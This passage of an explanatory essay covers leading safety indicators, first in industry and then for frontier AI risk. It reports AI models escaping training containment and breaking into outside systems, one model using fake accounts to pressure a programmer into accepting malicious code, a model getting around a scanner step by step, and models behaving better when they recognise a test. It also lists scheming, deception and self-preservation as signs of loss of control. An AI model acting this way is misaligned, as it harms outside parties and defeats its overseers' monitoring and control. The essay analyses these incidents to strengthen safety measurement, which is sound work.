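Chance can greatly weaken the correlation between an indicator and observed injury rates. Suppose the true injury rates at a group of sites with 100 workers each average 1 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true rates have a variance of 0.25, and Poisson chance adds 1.0 to the variance of each year's figures, so only a fifth of the observed variance between sites reflects real differences. Even an indicator that tracked the true rate perfectly would have a correlation of no more than 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with the observed rate, and a merely good one could easily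 appear worthless. Chance can also make a bad indicator look good if researchers test dozens of indicators on a few sites and publish the ones that happen to fit. For process safety, the injury rate would be the wrong outcome even if it were perfectly precise, as Texas City showed.

The outcome must also be one that the control can affect. Norway's offshore installations report how often equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, fire detectors and pressure safety valves passes its tests. Bellamy and Sol note that the results did not correlate significantly with leaks of oil and gas. But a fire detector is meant to keep a leak that has caught fire from becoming a disaster, not to prevent the leak, so a fair test would measure how often fires escalate.

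### Warnings that people act on

If a warning leads someone to fix a problem and so prevents an accident, the warning looks false. Suppose an indicator flags 100 of 1,000 sites. Without repairs, 20 per cent of the flagged sites would have a serious leak within the year, compared with 2 per cent of the other 900. Managers respond to the warnings and cut the risk at the flagged sites to 2 per cent. Two flagged sites and 18 others then have leaks, which is the same rate in both groups. An analyst who didn't know about the repairs would conclude that the indicator predicts nothing, although it helped to prevent 18 leaks.

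The same difficulty affects safety work in general. *Unravelling the Gordian knot of leading indicators* (Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), a review of 468 publications, links it to the popularity of lagging indicators, because the success of safety work is invisible and organisations prefer to count something tangible.

Researchers can test an indicator on records from before managers began to use it, when its warnings could not yet prompt repairs that prevented accidents. They can also record what technicians find when they respond to a warning, since a corroded pipe confirms the warning whether or not it ever bursts. They need to inspect some unflagged sites for comparison, because a determined inspector will find faults almost anywhere. They also need to decide in advance which findings would count as confirmation, because otherwise the owner of a useless indicator can claim every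 year without an accident as a success.

### What the reviews found

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority commissioned a review of 174 documents on indicators in high-risk industries, published from 2009 onwards. According to *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, a summary in the oil industry magazine JPT, the reviewers found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of major accidents, and no proof that using indicators has any effect.

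The Dutch safety scientist Paul Swuste and his colleagues reached a similar view in two papers. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen et al., 2016) concluded that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet". *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen et al., 2019) added that little empirical research had been published and that nobody had demonstrated the expected connection between leading and lagging indicators. It judged most published indicators not "solid" enough, but did not count the studies behind that judgment.

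The 2024 review by Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues is more systematic and seems more encouraging. It covers 48 studies of workplace safety, most often in construction and energy. In 27 of them, the reviewers found evidence that at least some leading indicators were associated with better safety outcomes. The effect was unclear in 20 and absent in one.

The quality of the studies is poor. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in seven, moderate in 27 and high in 14, and none was a controlled comparison. Seventeen measured the indicator and the outcome at the same time, so they cannot show which changed first. Only five counted deaths. The review's broad definition of leading indicators also includes new guidelines, tools and procedures, which 15 studies examined. A study of whether a new procedure reduces accidents does not test whether a measurement predicts them. All 15 reported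 an improvement, but only three gave its statistical significance.

Major accidents are so rare, and the studies so small, that researchers would probably have missed a real relationship, so these findings don't prove that indicators fail to predict major accidents. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues want common definitions and prospective comparisons between groups, so that future reviewers can pool results. For now they think leading indicators are most valuable when an organisation tailors them to its own key risk control systems and checks whether those systems still work.

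## Early-warning indicators for AI risk

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt indicators and thresholds like those used in other dangerous industries. They want warning of misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and of loss of control, in which a model acts outside its limits and its operators cannot stop it.

### Thresholds for risks and safeguards

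A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score in a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards against that risk work, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) links the two in an if-then rule. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and the developer should pause if it can't achieve that. For example, a developer might decide that once a model completes half of a set of expert hacking tasks, its filters must block 99 per cent of attempted misuse. Both thresholds should follow from a stated risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept.

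This pair differs from HSE's "dual assurance", in which both indicators measure protection. A key risk indicator measures the hazard itself, such as the tonnage of flammable liquid at a storage site. That tonnage hardly changes, but AI models become more capable with each release, so adequate safeguards may become too weak within months even if none of them has deteriorated.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

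The scores rate written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than it promises. But without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is in the right place or notice when the developer changes it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do.

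### Capability tests as warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, because it could do harm before release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice.

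OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company decided that an unfinished model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

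So the indicator led to action before release, though it was not the only cause. OpenAI's other stated reason for slowing down was an incident in July, when its models escaped their controls during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the break-in might itself show that OpenAI had passed the Critical threshold. Either way, a real company had suffered a break-in weeks before the formal warning. Because the threshold is defined in words, people can dispute whether the model had crossed it, which a numerical score would at least have settled.

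Repeated tests can also show how fast models are approaching a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If performance keeps doubling at that rate, a developer whose model is halfway to a threshold has about eight months to prepare.

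### Signs of loss of control

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Two other schemes look for signs of what it tends to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people
- deception
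- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- skilled pursuit of a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

The Institute says all seven signs have already appeared, in experiments and in real use, so the existence of a sign no longer gives any warning. The warning levels depend mostly on how widespread the signs are and, at the top of the scale, on harm.

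| Level | What observers find |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls broken, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

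Levels 1 to 3 could serve as leading indicators of a catastrophe, but by levels 4 and 5 harm has begun. The levels have no numerical thresholds, so two analysts could place the same evidence differently. In July 2026, for example, a model in an AISI test made fake accounts to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code. This arguably combined deception, manipulation and an attempt to gain unauthorised access, which points to level 4, but it happened during an evaluation and caused no harm, as at level 1. The levels also don't adjust for how much AI is used. If use grows tenfold, incidents may go from sporadic to widespread while the rate per task stays the same.

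Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, uses a single score instead. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents its findings for the third quarter of 2025 and calls honesty an early-warning indicator for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The score comes from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs when it has a reason to lie. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

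A number like this is easy to track from one model to the next. The argument for it is plausible, but someone still has to show that models with low scores cause more trouble in use.

### Containment as a worked example

HSE's method starts with one accident and the controls against it. The illustration below applies the method to the containment of training runs, using real events and a hypothetical set of indicators.

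The accident to prevent is a model in training reaching the internet and damaging someone else's computers, as happened to Hugging Face. Causes include a gap in a network filter and a shared service that links machines meant to be separate. The main control is isolation, backed by monitoring and an emergency stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes containment the main safeguard during research. The company does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm at that stage, according to a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The outcome to measure is whether any model in training exchanges data with the internet and, if one does, whether its output stops before it causes damage.

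This control failed in use on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

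OpenAI had published a standard for this a month earlier. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If the September alert was of that kind, detection worked but the response took five times as long as the standard allowed.

OpenAI can now stop a model faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This is a good standard to test because a drill has a clear pass or fail result. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the model, so the whole interval from escape to stop needs a separate indicator. In September, an order given as soon as the employee acknowledged the alert would have ended the output after about 16 minutes, while one given after two and a half hours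 would have made almost no difference.

| Indicator | Type | Known so far | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments attacked by testers since their last change | Activity | OpenAI tests containment continually | Share covered, and a tolerance |
| Planned attacks that get through | Test failure | Some did | Number of attempts, severity, time to repair |
| Practice halts slower than 35 seconds | Test failure | The standard | Number of drills and their results |
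| Models that reach the internet | In-use failure | July and September 2026 | Number of runs that could have done so |
| Time from escape to stop | In-use failure | About 2 hours 40 minutes in September | A target, and figures for other incidents |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* is the source for the entry on planned attacks. It reports that the company's strongest models found ways through the containment when assigned to attack it. Under HSE's approach, senior managers would set the tolerances, rather than the team whose training run would be delayed by a halt.

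The missing denominators matter a great deal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to break in. The first rate is closer to the probability that containment fails when a model tests it.

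### Do test results forecast behaviour in use?

A direct test of an AI evaluation's predictive validity would compare the failure rate a developer predicts before release with the rate it finds afterwards. Few developers have published both numbers for the same model.

Chance alone makes rare behaviour hard to forecast. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily sessions. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. These estimates apply to real use only if the trials resemble it.

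Real incidents can make tests more realistic. OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new model after incidents. In one, the model got around a scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company then built evaluations from the incidents. These evaluations can show whether the next model repeats a known failure. To find out whether they also predict new failures, OpenAI would have to use them to make a forecast and compare it with later incidents.

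The AISI incident led to a more revealing experiment, which tested whether a model's answers predict its actions. AISI had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards against hacking disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

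Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the case in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks. This information indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

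With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 per cent. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

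Most of these models would therefore have scored well on a questionnaire about harm, and their scores would have predicted little about what they did. This also weakens the case for using an honesty score as a warning of loss of control, since a model can answer truthfully and then act against its answer. Observing what the model does during the task provides better evidence.

### When the model recognises the test

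Observing a model's behaviour in a test can mislead if the model recognises the test. In the replays, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, and models that mention this generally don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

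A measured failure rate can fall simply because models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 2 per cent. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, even though behaviour in real use has not changed.

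A good score is therefore weak reassurance unless the tester also reports how often the model recognised the test and how it behaved when it did not. Even those figures can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. A bad score is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this when the people involved were real. Its reasons were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any programmer who uses an AI assistant might have.

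Such excuses can also hide failures in use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic incident in which the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. Counts of failures in use will miss such cases unless reviewers check the model's actions as well as its explanation.

### The dispute over perplexity

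A model can't easily talk its way around a measure of raw ability, which is one attraction of perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. If the model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over n pieces:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

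Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. This pairs a key risk indicator with a key control indicator. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. By the time it fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, models were solving open mathematical problems.

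Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that a limit based on loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. By Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

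OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Anyone relying on it would have had no warning of that progress, though perplexity has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models anyone can download, capability scores at a constant perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading developers, but if it holds for them, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

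Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer training a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would then have probability zero, which would make the perplexity infinite and the model appear incapable. An auditor would spot this trick, but might miss subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides up text. Results are hard to compare across companies, because each tests on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a common test. They worry, too, that developers would keep finding better training methods under a cap and catch up quickly once it was lifted.

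They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits with an outside adjudicator. It seems right to treat perplexity the same way, as one warning among several. A sharp fall in perplexity is a good reason to expect a more capable model, and it appears before the later stages of training, but a steady figure doesn't justify less caution.

### How AI differs from a refinery

A refinery may run the same equipment for decades, long enough for its operators to compare its indicators with its leaks. AI developers replace their models every few months, and an indicator that worked for one model may not work for the next. No leading AI model stays in service for the 100 months that Hallowell and colleagues needed to make useful predictions from injury rates. There is also no record of AI catastrophes against which to test an indicator, so researchers have to predict something more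 common, such as escapes from containment, and argue that it leads to the disaster they fear. Unlike a faulty alarm, an AI model may also behave better when it is being watched.

AI incidents are in some ways easier to study than industrial accidents. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay an incident many times and change one set of facts at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the Texas City explosion with one alarm repaired. Replays let researchers test causes directly instead of inferring them from correlations, as studies of mines and chemical plants had to. Developers can also keep complete logs and search them again when they learn what to look for. Anthropic did this in August and found an incident that had happened in January.

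Tests of AI models are cheap enough to repeat many times, which can reduce chance error to a level few safety managers could hope for, provided the tests vary. A thousand runs of one scenario show little about how a model will behave in another, which is why AISI's larger follow-up used 100 different scenarios. Developers can run the same varied set on every new model, and on unfinished versions during training, so they can spot worsening results while there is still time to change the model.
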